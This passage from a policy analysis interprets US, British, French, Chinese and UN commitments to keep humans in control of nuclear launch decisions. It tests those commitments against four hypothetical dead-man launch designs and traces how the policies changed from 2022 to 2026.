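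The word "terminate" is harder to reconcile with the permissive reading. Once armed, Design A stays active until someone switches it off. Loss of contact is one of its triggers, so the people entitled to switch it off will probably be dead or unable to reach it by the time it is ready to launch. Suppose a successor emerges an hour later, learns that the enemy is willing to stop, and decides to end the war. If Design A is still waiting for sensor data, the successor may have no working link through which to disarm it. If it works like Perimeter and has already launched, the command rockets will have finished their half-hour broadcast and the missiles will have launched. In either case, no human could carry out the president's decision to terminate.

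A defender might argue that the Department promised a human in the loop for ending nuclear use, but did not promise that ending it would always be possible. That is a fair argument for missiles in flight, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile and the United States does not think its missiles violate its own policy. But it does not apply to a machine that has not yet fired, which a President ought to be able to stop and cannot. A system that disarmed itself after a few hours unless someone renewed the permission would be easier to defend, although it could still launch within those hours.

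The table gives the result for each design. These verdicts are readings of the text and not official positions.

| Design | Strict reading: a person must act at the time to execute | Permissive reading: arming or advance approval is enough | Effect of "terminate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (automatic) | Forbids | Permits | Counts heavily against the design, since it may outlive everyone able to stop it |
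| B (last crew) | Permits, if a President approved the launch in advance | Permits | Counts against it somewhat; the crew can hold fire but may not hear that the war is over |
| C (sealed orders) | Permits, if a President wrote the orders | Permits | The same difficulty as for the crew in Design B |
| D (veto window) | Forbids | Permits | Little effect, since the leaders may be alive and able to stop further strikes |

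The strict reading fits the words better, because "all" and "terminate" would add almost nothing under the permissive one. Even the strict reading only rules out a machine launching by itself, and does not rule out a crew or a captain launching on the authority of a President who is dead.

### How firmly the sentence binds

The answers to the five questions are as follows.

| Question | Answer for the 2022 Posture Review |
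|---|---|
| Does it cover this kind of machine? | Yes. It names no technology, so older automation counts as well as AI |
| Which stage does it govern? | Informing, executing and ending; it assumes that the President decides |
| Must a person act at the time? | For executing, probably; it does not fix when the President must decide |
| Whom does it bind, and how firmly? | The executive branch, as a policy that a President can change |
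| Does it allow exceptions? | None in so many words, but the government can narrow what counts as "critical" |

Federal law requires the Department of Defense to produce a posture review but leaves the content to the administration. Launch officers follow orders and plans, not the Posture Review, so its promise to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions affects what they do only if it is carried into the guidance and plans. According to the review, the President approves the guidance on how nuclear weapons may be used, and the Secretary of Defense approves all the plans that follow from it, after lawyers have checked them against the law of war. In 2022 the Department intended to update the guidance, which was last issued in 2020 under the first Trump administration. A President could therefore change the practice by changing the guidance, without altering the public promise, and outsiders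 might not find out.

### From the AI commission to the 2024 memorandum

In March 2021, the year before the review, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel created by Congress, recommended in its final report that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The commission regarded the requirement for human authorization as existing policy. Its recommendation addressed AI and the authorization of a launch. The Posture Review went further by also covering the steps before and after the decision, whatever technology performs them.

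Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy on the National Security Council staff, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people in the field tended to ask why they should bring AI into nuclear policy for the first time when they had so many other problems. Those problems were practical, such as how many more weapons the country needed and delays in large modernization programs. The podcast's introduction also lists an argument that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, whereas Russia does. If that is right, the United States gave up little by making the promise, because its planners did not want such a system, and the promise would be tested only if that changed.

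In January 2023 the Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomy in weapon systems. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the central standard is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article by a former chief AI officer of the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, says the directive also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing.

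It is unclear whether this standard covers a nuclear dead-man device. The central sentence contains no exception for nuclear weapons. But the directive governs weapon systems, and an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Staff officers pick the targets in a nuclear war plan long before any war. A machine like Perimeter would choose only the moment of launch, so its builders could argue that it selects no targets and is communications equipment. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which is mostly about conventional weapons, that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That disagreement would make the builders' argument hard to refute.

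Even if the directive does apply, its standard is looser than the Posture Review's because "appropriate" is a matter of degree. The Department could decide that when an enemy has killed the leadership, the appropriate level of human judgment is whatever judgment the leaders exercised beforehand. The directive would then permit Design A, provided the machine passed its tests.

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. The accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from the nuclear actions that the Posture Review describes. This made the commitment an instruction to agencies. An official who had to approve a new system could check it against a list of prohibited uses, which is easier than deciding whether the United States was still "maintaining" a human in the loop. The framework was also narrower than the Posture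 Review because it dealt only with AI. It would not have covered a fully automatic dead-man device built without AI, which the Posture Review, read strictly, forbids.

### What the Trump administration has kept and dropped

It is unclear whether the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review still applies under President Trump's second administration. It superseded the guidance in the 2018 review, but Colby has since called that earlier guidance sufficient. If he meant that the 2018 review was back in force, the promise to keep a human in the loop was no longer part of the current review. The administration repeated the promise in May 2026, however, so it remains at least a stated position.

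The explicit 2024 ban on using AI to remove people from nuclear launch has probably been rescinded. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, confirms that the rescinded document is Biden's from October 2024. The framework of prohibited uses that contained the ban accompanied Biden's memorandum, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance. The new memorandum never mentions nuclear weapons, so its public text doesn't replace the ban with anything specific.

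It does contain a general requirement that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a person on the loop. An AI version of Design D would meet this definition, because the President can see the clock running and cancel. An AI version of Design A would meet it only until contact failed, after which nobody could monitor or correct the system.

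One stronger argument against automatic launch comes from the memorandum's requirement that AI systems fit within the chain of command, which it defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals". A machine is not an individual, so it could not inherit authority when the people above it died. A supporter of Design A would respond that the machine inherits nothing and only carries out an order that a President gave while alive. That response raises the dispute over "executing" again.

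Some of the replacement rules may never become public. Trump gave his officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, write a policy for AI in national security systems and issue a classified annex on sensitive matters. A nuclear rule might well belong in the annex. The directive's 2023 wording still applies to autonomous weapons until the Department replaces it. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

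Suppliers are unlikely to fill the gap. According to AP, the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Under the June memorandum, agencies must now end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the dispute left open who has the authority to set such limits. He wanted Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law. Congress had already done this in part for nuclear launch with section 1638.

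The documents that matter most for launch procedures are also changing. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of StratCom, are leading a review of the guidance on using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the new guidance will emphasize tactical weapons and limited strikes, and perhaps put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. Newsbomb's *Washington Times*, a Greek summary of an American newspaper article, quotes Colby as describing the review as narrower than the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and adds that official policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons has not changed. But the review also covers the responsibilities of StratCom's commander and the President's instructions to the Pentagon. A President who wanted to require a person at every step, or to grant a standing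 authorization, would do so in instructions of this kind, though the details are classified.

Colby has disclosed little, but what he has said suggests that he does not intend a dead-man design. He told StratCom's conference in Omaha on 5 August that he wanted to give the President "credible, rational nuclear options". A limited strike makes sense only if someone is alive to judge the enemy's response and to stop, so the word "terminate" matters more in a strategy built on such strikes than in one of massive retaliation. According to Newsbomb, one aim is to depend less on an automatic all-out reply. In context, "automatic" seems to mean a rigid plan, like the one that alarmed Rostow in 1968, rather than a machine.

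StratCom's own position since 2025 is harder to establish than the White House's. On the day of Colby's speech, Correll told reporters that combining conventional and nuclear forces would "raise the threshold" at which an adversary might consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war. That claim does not concern who must act for an American launch to go ahead, and his reported remarks do not show whether he reads the 2022 sentence strictly or permissively. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes how researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went to the conference to discuss their findings on AI in nuclear command and control with practitioners, but such conversations do not commit the command to anything.

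## The joint statement by the United States, Britain and France

Three months before the Posture Review appeared, the United States made much the same promise jointly with Britain and France. On 29 July 2022, the three countries submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this 1968 treaty, most countries forgo nuclear weapons, and five nuclear powers, including these three, accept a duty to pursue disarmament. In the seventh of the paper's nine points on reducing nuclear risk, the three countries promise to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They describe this as "consistent with long-standing policy".

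The paper never mentions artificial intelligence, so the promise also covers technology as old as Perimeter's, and it lists no exceptions. It applies to informing and executing a decision and, like the Posture Review, is written on the assumption that a person makes that decision. It has the legal force of a joint political statement. The three governments offered their points as elements that the review conference could endorse, but the conference ended without an agreed document.

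### How the wording differs from the Posture Review

The Posture Review's phrase, "in the loop", usually requires the process to wait for a person, but "control and involvement" does not. The joint paper therefore allows a weak argument for Design D (veto window) that the Posture Review's phrase rules out. A President who watches the clock and can cancel the launch has control in an ordinary sense, and one could call the watching a form of involvement. The argument is weak because, if the President were asleep, the launch would proceed with nobody involved in executing it.

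The joint wording is stricter in another respect, because the governments promise human control as well as involvement. A crew member who mechanically completes a checklist is in the loop, but it is doubtful whether that person controls the launch. A strict reader could therefore insist on someone at each critical step who is able to refuse. Design B (last crew) would pass this test if the officers in the bunker can decline to launch, as Hoffman's account of Perimeter suggests. It might fail if they only carry out procedures, as in Blair's account.

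For Design A (automatic), the most important point is that the statement commits to both human control and human involvement. A leader who arms the system and sets its triggers can claim to have exercised control in advance. But no person is involved when the machine later checks its sensors and sends the order. To conclude that Design A meets the commitment, a reader would have to count arming the system as involvement in everything that follows.

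The joint statement refers to "sovereign decisions", where the Posture Review refers to decisions by the President. The wording probably had to suit a British prime minister and a French president too, but it is also less specific. A sovereign decision belongs to a state, and the state's own law determines who may make it. An American general acting on Eisenhower's instructions would have been carrying out a sovereign decision, or perhaps making one. The phrase also makes it easier to rely on earlier permission, because a state's decision can stay in force after the person who made it has died.

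The joint paper omits two expressions used in the Posture Review, "in all cases" and "terminate". The first adds emphasis but perhaps little meaning, since the joint paper has no exceptions anyway. The omission of "terminate" matters more. A good textual argument against Design A under the Posture Review was that the machine might still be running after everyone able to switch it off had died. That argument can't be made from the joint paper, which contains no promise about ending a nuclear war.

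The table gives the result for each design. As before, these verdicts are readings of the text and not official positions.

| Design | Strict reading: a person must take part in each critical step at the time | Permissive reading: control exercised in advance is enough | Compared with the Posture Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (automatic) | Forbids | Permits | Easier to defend, since the paper is silent on ending a war |
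| B (last crew) | Permits, if the crew can refuse | Permits | Easier on who gave the approval, harder if the crew has no real choice |
| C (sealed orders) | Permits | Permits | Easier, since the orders need not come from a President |
| D (veto window) | Forbids, though less clearly | Permits | Easier, since the process need not wait for a person |

In the joint paper, the governments also undertake to keep instituting procedures for "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time" to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. This counts against Design D, which treats a leader's hesitation as consent, but only weakly, because the paper sets no minimum time and the present American procedure may already leave a President only minutes. The governments also say that their weapons remain under "persistent positive control". This may not exclude a system designed to work after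 control has broken down, although it sounds as if it would. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, incidents and unauthorized detonations, and the builders of a dead-man system would reply that its launch was authorized beforehand.

The statement also refers to long-standing policy. British submarines already carried sealed orders when Britain signed it, so British officials are very unlikely to have thought that the commitment forbade such orders. Any reading that rules out Design C implies that Britain was already violating the commitment when it made it.

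### Britain's promise of political control

A month earlier, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence had promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. It also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

Ministers have hardly changed this wording since. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeated it almost exactly in an answer reported by the news site UK Defence Journal. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons recommended that Britain lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) restated the promise of human political control, but neither accepted nor explicitly rejected a ban.

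It is unclear how much the British sentence covers. Because it appears in an AI strategy, it can be read as a promise about AI only, which would exclude the letters of last resort. The grammar supports a wider reading, since control that holds "regardless of" AI should also hold where there is no AI. On that reading, the letters have to meet the standard.

No American text contains the word "political." The word suggests control by elected leaders, so a launch on a naval officer's own initiative would break the promise even though the officer is human. However, the sentence does not require a person at each step, whereas the joint paper, read strictly, does.

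The ministry has explained what it means by control of other weapons. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy published alongside the strategy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this could be real-time supervision or control "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". Its example is a ship whose defenses against hypersonic weapons may have to open fire faster than a human could react. The 2024 response to the Lords defines human involvement more broadly, to include every point in a system's life where authorized people use their judgment to direct or limit it, including testing and training before anyone uses the system.

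The joint paper also uses the words "control" and "involvement". If Britain meant the same things by them there, a prime minister who set the triggers of Design A would be exercising control, and the engineers who tested it would provide some of the involvement. Britain would then hold the permissive reading of the joint paper.

These passages are weak evidence for that conclusion. The ministry wrote them about AI-enabled weapons in general, does not mention nuclear weapons in them, and insists that the right kind of control depends on the context. It could consistently demand much more control over a nuclear launch than over a ship's guns. In the same policy, it also states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapon systems and does not intend to develop them. This is some reason to doubt that it would want Design A, but the government declined in 2024 to adopt a definition of autonomous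 weapons, so it is unclear which systems the statement covers.

### Whether sealed orders count as human control

Britain's letters of last resort arguably count as human control, because people are involved at every stage, from the prime minister who writes the letter to the crew that carries it out, and the instruction comes from an elected politician.

However, "at all times" should include the hours after the prime minister's death, and control ordinarily means being able to change what happens. People carry out a dead person's will, but nobody would say the dead person controls the estate. Once communication with London is lost, no British politician can tell the commander that the enemy has offered a ceasefire or that he is about to retaliate against the wrong country.

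The answer also depends on which option the prime minister chose. An order to retaliate or to hold fire is at least a political decision, though one made earlier. An instruction to use one's own judgment leaves the decision to a naval officer, which is human control but hardly political control. Placing the submarine under an ally's command returns control to politicians, but in another country, so it is difficult to say whose sovereign decision a launch would be.

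Ministers have not answered the question directly. When Lord West asked about AI in nuclear command systems, the defence minister Lord Coaker replied that "only the Prime Minister can authorise" the use of British nuclear weapons, according to the UK Defence Journal. His answer is consistent with the letters if written authorization remains valid after the prime minister's death. It is harder to reconcile with an instruction that leaves the choice to the commander, unless permission to choose counts as authorization. Coaker added that the government has a long-standing policy of not discussing nuclear command and control in detail. The nuclear passages of the 2022 strategy and the 2024 response do not mention the letters either.

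Britain presumably regards the letters as compatible with its promise, since it keeps both. But if a political decision made in advance counts as "human political control", the British sentence does not rule out Design A, because a prime minister could arm such a machine and set its conditions. If control has to continue after the prime minister's death, the sentence rules out both the machine and the letters. Only the joint paper lets Britain keep the letters and still rule out Design A, because it also requires human involvement in executing the decision, which a submarine's captain and crew provide and Design A lacks.

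A witness had warned the Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that using AI in pre-delegated nuclear launch was "an extremely dangerous concept". The witness also argued against backing up deterrence with "so-called dead hands", even if they might strengthen it for a while. The government did not address this warning in its answer on nuclear command.

### France

French policy follows the joint text closely. The Arms Control Association lists three French statements: the 2022 working paper, a 2024 summit document that reuses its wording, and the national report that France submitted before the 2026 review conference, which refers back to the 2022 commitment in a section headed "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". None of these contains a separate French standard comparable to Britain's political control, so the verdicts on the joint paper are also the best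 available on France. What "sovereign decisions" means for France therefore depends largely on French law and procedure, which determine whose decision it is and whether anyone may take it in advance.

### From three governments to many

The United States tried to win wider support for the sentence by including it in the February 2023 draft of a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but the later version has no nuclear sentence. The wording reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible AI in the military domain. The Arms Control Association names the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the states that endorsed the blueprint.

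The 2024 Blueprint repeats the 2022 paper's words about informing and executing sovereign decisions but words the commitment differently. In 2022 the three governments wrote that they "will maintain" human control and involvement. The larger group that agreed to the Blueprint called it "especially crucial to maintain" them, without specifying who has to do so. This wording is easy for most states to support, because they have no nuclear weapons to control, but it is hard to hold a nuclear-armed state such as Pakistan to it. The Blueprint also addresses a narrower subject, military AI, than the 2022 paper does.

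American diplomacy similarly narrowed the promise. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told an online briefing that Washington had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons, as had Britain and France. He said the United States would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. The News International reported this as a declaration that only humans, and never AI, would make decisions on deploying nuclear weapons. That description covers the decision but leaves out informing and executing it, which take up most of the joint paper's sentence.

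### The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It demands that "human control and oversight" continue over these systems, "including those that integrate" AI. The word "including" extends the demand to older automation. A separate paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, how they put this into practice.

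Design A fails the demand because nobody controls or oversees the machine after contact is lost. Designs B and C pass, since a crew or a captain has to act. Design D probably passes too, because "oversight" describes what a person on the loop does. But an AI version of Design D would conflict with the other paragraph, because a machine that starts the launch clock on its own has arguably initiated the decision. None of this is legally binding, as the Assembly cannot impose a legal duty on the nuclear powers by making a demand.

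The United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that tracks UN proceedings. It passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions in the full General Assembly. A separate Assembly vote on its paragraph about AI's technical flaws, such as hallucinations, was 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. A broader resolution on military AI passed at the same session by 167 to 5 with only 5 abstentions, so the nuclear subject seems to have divided states much more than AI itself did.

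No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. China, India and Pakistan abstained and the other six opposed it, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The six included the United States, Britain and France, the three governments that had promised human control in 2022. In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered on 31 October, they said they opposed the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the "potential benefits" of AI applications. The complaint has some basis, since the resolution acknowledges opportunities for verifying and advancing disarmament but not for early warning or for helping leaders in a crisis.

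The stated reason does not conflict with human control, and in the next sentence the three governments repeated their 2022 commitment almost word for word. They may also have disliked the request to publish how they put human control into practice, which would be awkward for a British government that does not discuss the details of command and control, but they did not say so. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's objection to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology, which it raised against the broader resolution on military AI. Klare considers the nuclear vote consistent with that objection, which is plausible but is not an official explanation.

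The joint explanation of vote also shows that the United States had not dropped the promise it made with Britain and France in 2022. The resolution's preamble could suggest otherwise, because it credits the 2022 formula to France and Britain alone and mentions the United States only for its statement with China. The United States joined the explanation in October, during Trump's second term, about seven months before the same administration's national report of May 2026.

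The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. Forty-four states abstained on that paragraph and eight voted against it.

### The 2026 treaty review

The national report that the United States prepared for the 2026 NPT review conference returned to the language of the Posture Review but left out the words "all actions critical to". As quoted by the Arms Control Association, it promises to retain a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". The omitted words supported the strict reading, in which each critical action needs its own person. Without them, one person somewhere in the informing and one somewhere in the executing might be enough, and the officer who arms Design A could more plausibly count as the human in the loop. The omission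 may only have been meant to shorten a long sentence, but it leaves less textual support for the strict reading.

Proposals at the conference to keep humans in control of nuclear command had "unusually broad support" in the early stages, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). The second revision of the draft outcome document called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", Elbahtimy reported in *One Day To Go*, a newsletter article from the end of the conference. That wording would have been stricter than anything the three Western powers had signed. A machine built to act after its operators stop responding is not under full and effective human control when it acts, whatever they decided earlier. Britain would also have found its letters of last resort harder to defend, because a prime minister who has died does not have full or, in any useful sense, continuing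 control over a submarine.

Elbahtimy found that the third revision removed all explicit language on human control and replaced it with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. If that is right, the United States, Britain and France did not oppose a demand for human control in drafts of a treaty document a few months after voting against one at the UN. That would support their claim that they had objected to the rest of the UN resolution. But not objecting to a draft is a weak form of consent, since a government can wait for another to object or for the whole text to fail.

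The 2026 NPT Review Conference closed after four weeks without agreeing on the text, the third in a row to end without a consensus document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The main dispute was over Iran. In Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, diplomats said the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran and the Iranian delegation refused to accept it. A compromise would not have produced a treaty-wide commitment on human control, because the drafters had already removed that commitment from the text.

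## The 2024 US–China statement and the nuclear states without one

China took no part in the 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France, but it joined a public statement on the subject when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's official summary of the meeting, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This one-sentence commitment covers the decision but not informing or executing it, which the three Western governments had included. A leader who arms an automatic system and then loses contact with it could therefore more easily claim to have kept this commitment than the 2022 one.

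### One sentence in two languages

Each government published its own readout, and the presidents signed no joint text. The commitment appears in a different place in each readout. In the American one, it comes between a sentence about the risks of AI systems and one about developing military AI prudently, but the sentence stating the commitment does not mention AI.

Han and Yang reported the Chinese original for the state news agency Xinhua. The commitment is the last clause of a long sentence that opens with AI governance: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "it should remain the case that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons". The character 由 marks who does something, so the clause stresses that humans, and nothing else, do the controlling. After several clauses about AI, the obvious alternative is AI. Xinhua's short English summary, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI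 cooperation* (2024), made this explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

The official English translation, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states the commitment in a separate sentence, again without mentioning AI. Like the Chinese original, it omits the caution about military AI. A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson published a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes that caution and closely matches the American text. China probably left the caution out of its first version to shorten it, not because it objected to it.

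The placement matters for a machine like Perimeter, which doesn't need AI. The phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" doesn't mention any technology, so the commitment as worded covers such a machine. But the context supports reading it as limited to AI, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also supported that reading when he presented the agreement to reporters as a step on "AI safety and risk". The wider reading fits the English texts better, although a government that built a simple automatic launcher could still cite the Chinese sentence as a reasonable defense.

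### How China came to agree

American officials and advisers had wanted such a promise for some time. The AI commission recommended in 2021 that the United States seek one from China and Russia, and Paul Dean of the State Department later said the United States would welcome it. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the United States had spent months pressing China to drop its long resistance to nuclear arms talks. Officials from the two countries had held such talks in November 2023, but the talks then stalled. In May 2024 the two governments met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI, which apparently did not cover nuclear decisions.

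In September 2024 China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action at the summit in South Korea. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024), presented the document as a ban, although the Blueprint only called human control "especially crucial to maintain". About two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing when a reporter asked whether China's position had changed. He said only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had when the presidents met at Woodside a year earlier.

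The difference in wording may explain part of the change. The Blueprint repeats the Western formula about informing and executing decisions, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. The narrower commitment is easier to accept for a country that is automating its warning systems or wants to keep that option. Neither government gave this as the reason, and China may have objected to something else in the Blueprint or preferred to deal directly with Washington.

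Sullivan described the agreement as the first time the United States and China had made this statement. The United States had already made a stronger promise in 2022, so the new element was China's consent. WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report, called it the first such statement by China. Sullivan said nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and that the longer-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would fail to agree on "basically anything" in either field. The statement was therefore partly a test of whether the two governments could agree at all.

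GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) also reported months of Chinese resistance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that China's readout might reflect this reluctance, since the commitment appears in the final sentence of the main text. This placement is weak evidence because the passage on shared conclusions comes near the end of the readout anyway, with AI as its last subject.

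### The five questions

| Question | Answer for the 2024 statement |
|---|---|
| Does it cover this kind of machine? | Probably, since the sentence names no technology; the context supports an AI-only reading |
| Which stage does it govern? | Only deciding. Informing, executing and ending are absent |
| Must a person act at the time? | Disputed; it depends on what "maintain human control" means |
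| Whom does it bind, and how firmly? | The two governments, politically; there is no signed text and no means of checking |
| Does it allow exceptions? | It lists none |

The statement is also weaker than the other joint texts because it only implies a commitment to act. In 2022 the three Western governments wrote that they "will maintain" human control, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain it. The difference is small in diplomacy, because a leader who affirms a need and then ignores it will still face embarrassment.

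The third question is the hard one. A defender of Design A (automatic) could argue that the president made the decision when arming it. The Posture Review weakens that argument because it also requires a human in "executing" the decision. The Lima sentence requires only human control over the decision, so the defender can say that the president exercised that control by choosing the conditions for launch.

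The ordinary meaning of the sentence counts against this reading. "Maintain" describes something that continues, and control normally includes the ability to change the result. Someone who sets a thermostat and is then locked out of the room has chosen the temperature but no longer controls it. A president who has lost contact with Design A is in the same position.

The defender can reply that control needs to last only until the president has decided, which happened when the system was armed. But the machine still had to judge whether an attack had taken place. If that judgment is part of deciding to use nuclear weapons, a machine made part of the decision, but if it is part of carrying out the decision, the sentence does not cover it.

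Judging whether an attack is real is more naturally treated as part of the decision to launch. When Carter's national security adviser received the false report of 2,200 missiles, the right response depended entirely on whether the attack was real. Under the permissive reading, the statement would also forbid almost nothing. People switch on every machine, including one that uses AI to choose when to launch, so the promise would exclude only a system that took over the weapons without anyone's permission, which neither government would have accepted anyway.

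The table applies both readings, and its verdicts are again interpretations of the wording.

| Design | Ordinary meaning: control must last until launch | Permissive reading: control exercised in advance is enough | If the statement covers only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (automatic) | Forbids | Permits | Not covered if built from older automation |
| B (last crew) | Permits, if the crew can hold fire | Permits | Not covered if built from older automation |
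| C (sealed orders) | Permits, since the commander is human | Permits | Not covered |
| D (veto window) | Probably forbids, since it can launch without a decision | Permits | Not covered if the clock and sensors use no AI |

The verdict on Design D is less certain here than under the Posture Review, as it was under the joint paper, because "control" does not require the process to wait.

Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University, took part in a US–China expert dialogue whose proposals appeared shortly before the September 2026 summit. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he urges the two governments to agree on the missing definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. He also proposes an explicit ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear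 weapons. Such a ban would settle the status of an AI-based Design A more clearly than the Lima sentence does, but it would not cover older automation. Neither government has endorsed his proposals.

### No first use and faster Chinese forces

China has officially promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and Asia Financial reports that its officials urged other powers in 2024 to do the same. This promise limits when a country may launch, but the Lima statement is about who decides, so a system could comply with one and break the other. For example, a version of Design A that waited for nuclear explosions on Chinese soil would comply with no first use, and might do so more reliably than a leader acting on a radar warning, but it would break the Lima statement on the ordinary reading.

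China's policy, like the American readiness to ride out a first strike, makes Design D unattractive but leaves a reason to want Designs A, B or C. China could therefore still be interested in a dead-man design.

The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe a move toward launching on warning, which means firing after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. China calls this "early warning counterstrike". The Pentagon also expects that by 2030 much of the Chinese arsenal will be at higher readiness and China will have more than 1,000 operational warheads, up from an estimated 500 in 2023. Chinese academics disputed this in semi-official meetings with Americans, saying that policy had not changed and that Western assessments were exaggerated. The Pentagon is describing a rival's plans from outside, so its account of the posture deserves some caution, although new silos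 and warning satellites are easier to observe than intentions.

If the Pentagon is right, it matters more that the Lima sentence doesn't cover how the leader is informed. A leader who plans to fire on warning has only minutes to decide and depends on whatever the sensors and software report, while one who plans to ride out an attack can wait for confirmation. China could automate the whole warning process and still keep its promise, as long as a person made the final choice. A launch on a false warning would undermine both policies, because China would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to and its leader would have controlled the decision only nominally.

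### The statement under Trump

At the Lima briefing a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that President-elect Trump would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he said, adding that a new administration makes its own decisions.

After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the White House published terms that covered tariffs, fentanyl, rare earths and soybeans but not human control of nuclear launch, according to the summary in Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on their May 2026 summit in Beijing mentions "strategic stability" and the denuclearization of North Korea, but neither AI nor human control of nuclear launch. In its national report to the treaty conference that same month, the administration repeated the American human-in-the-loop promise, so the omission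 in Beijing does not show that it had given up the principle.

AI returned to the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, citing China's Foreign Ministry, reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

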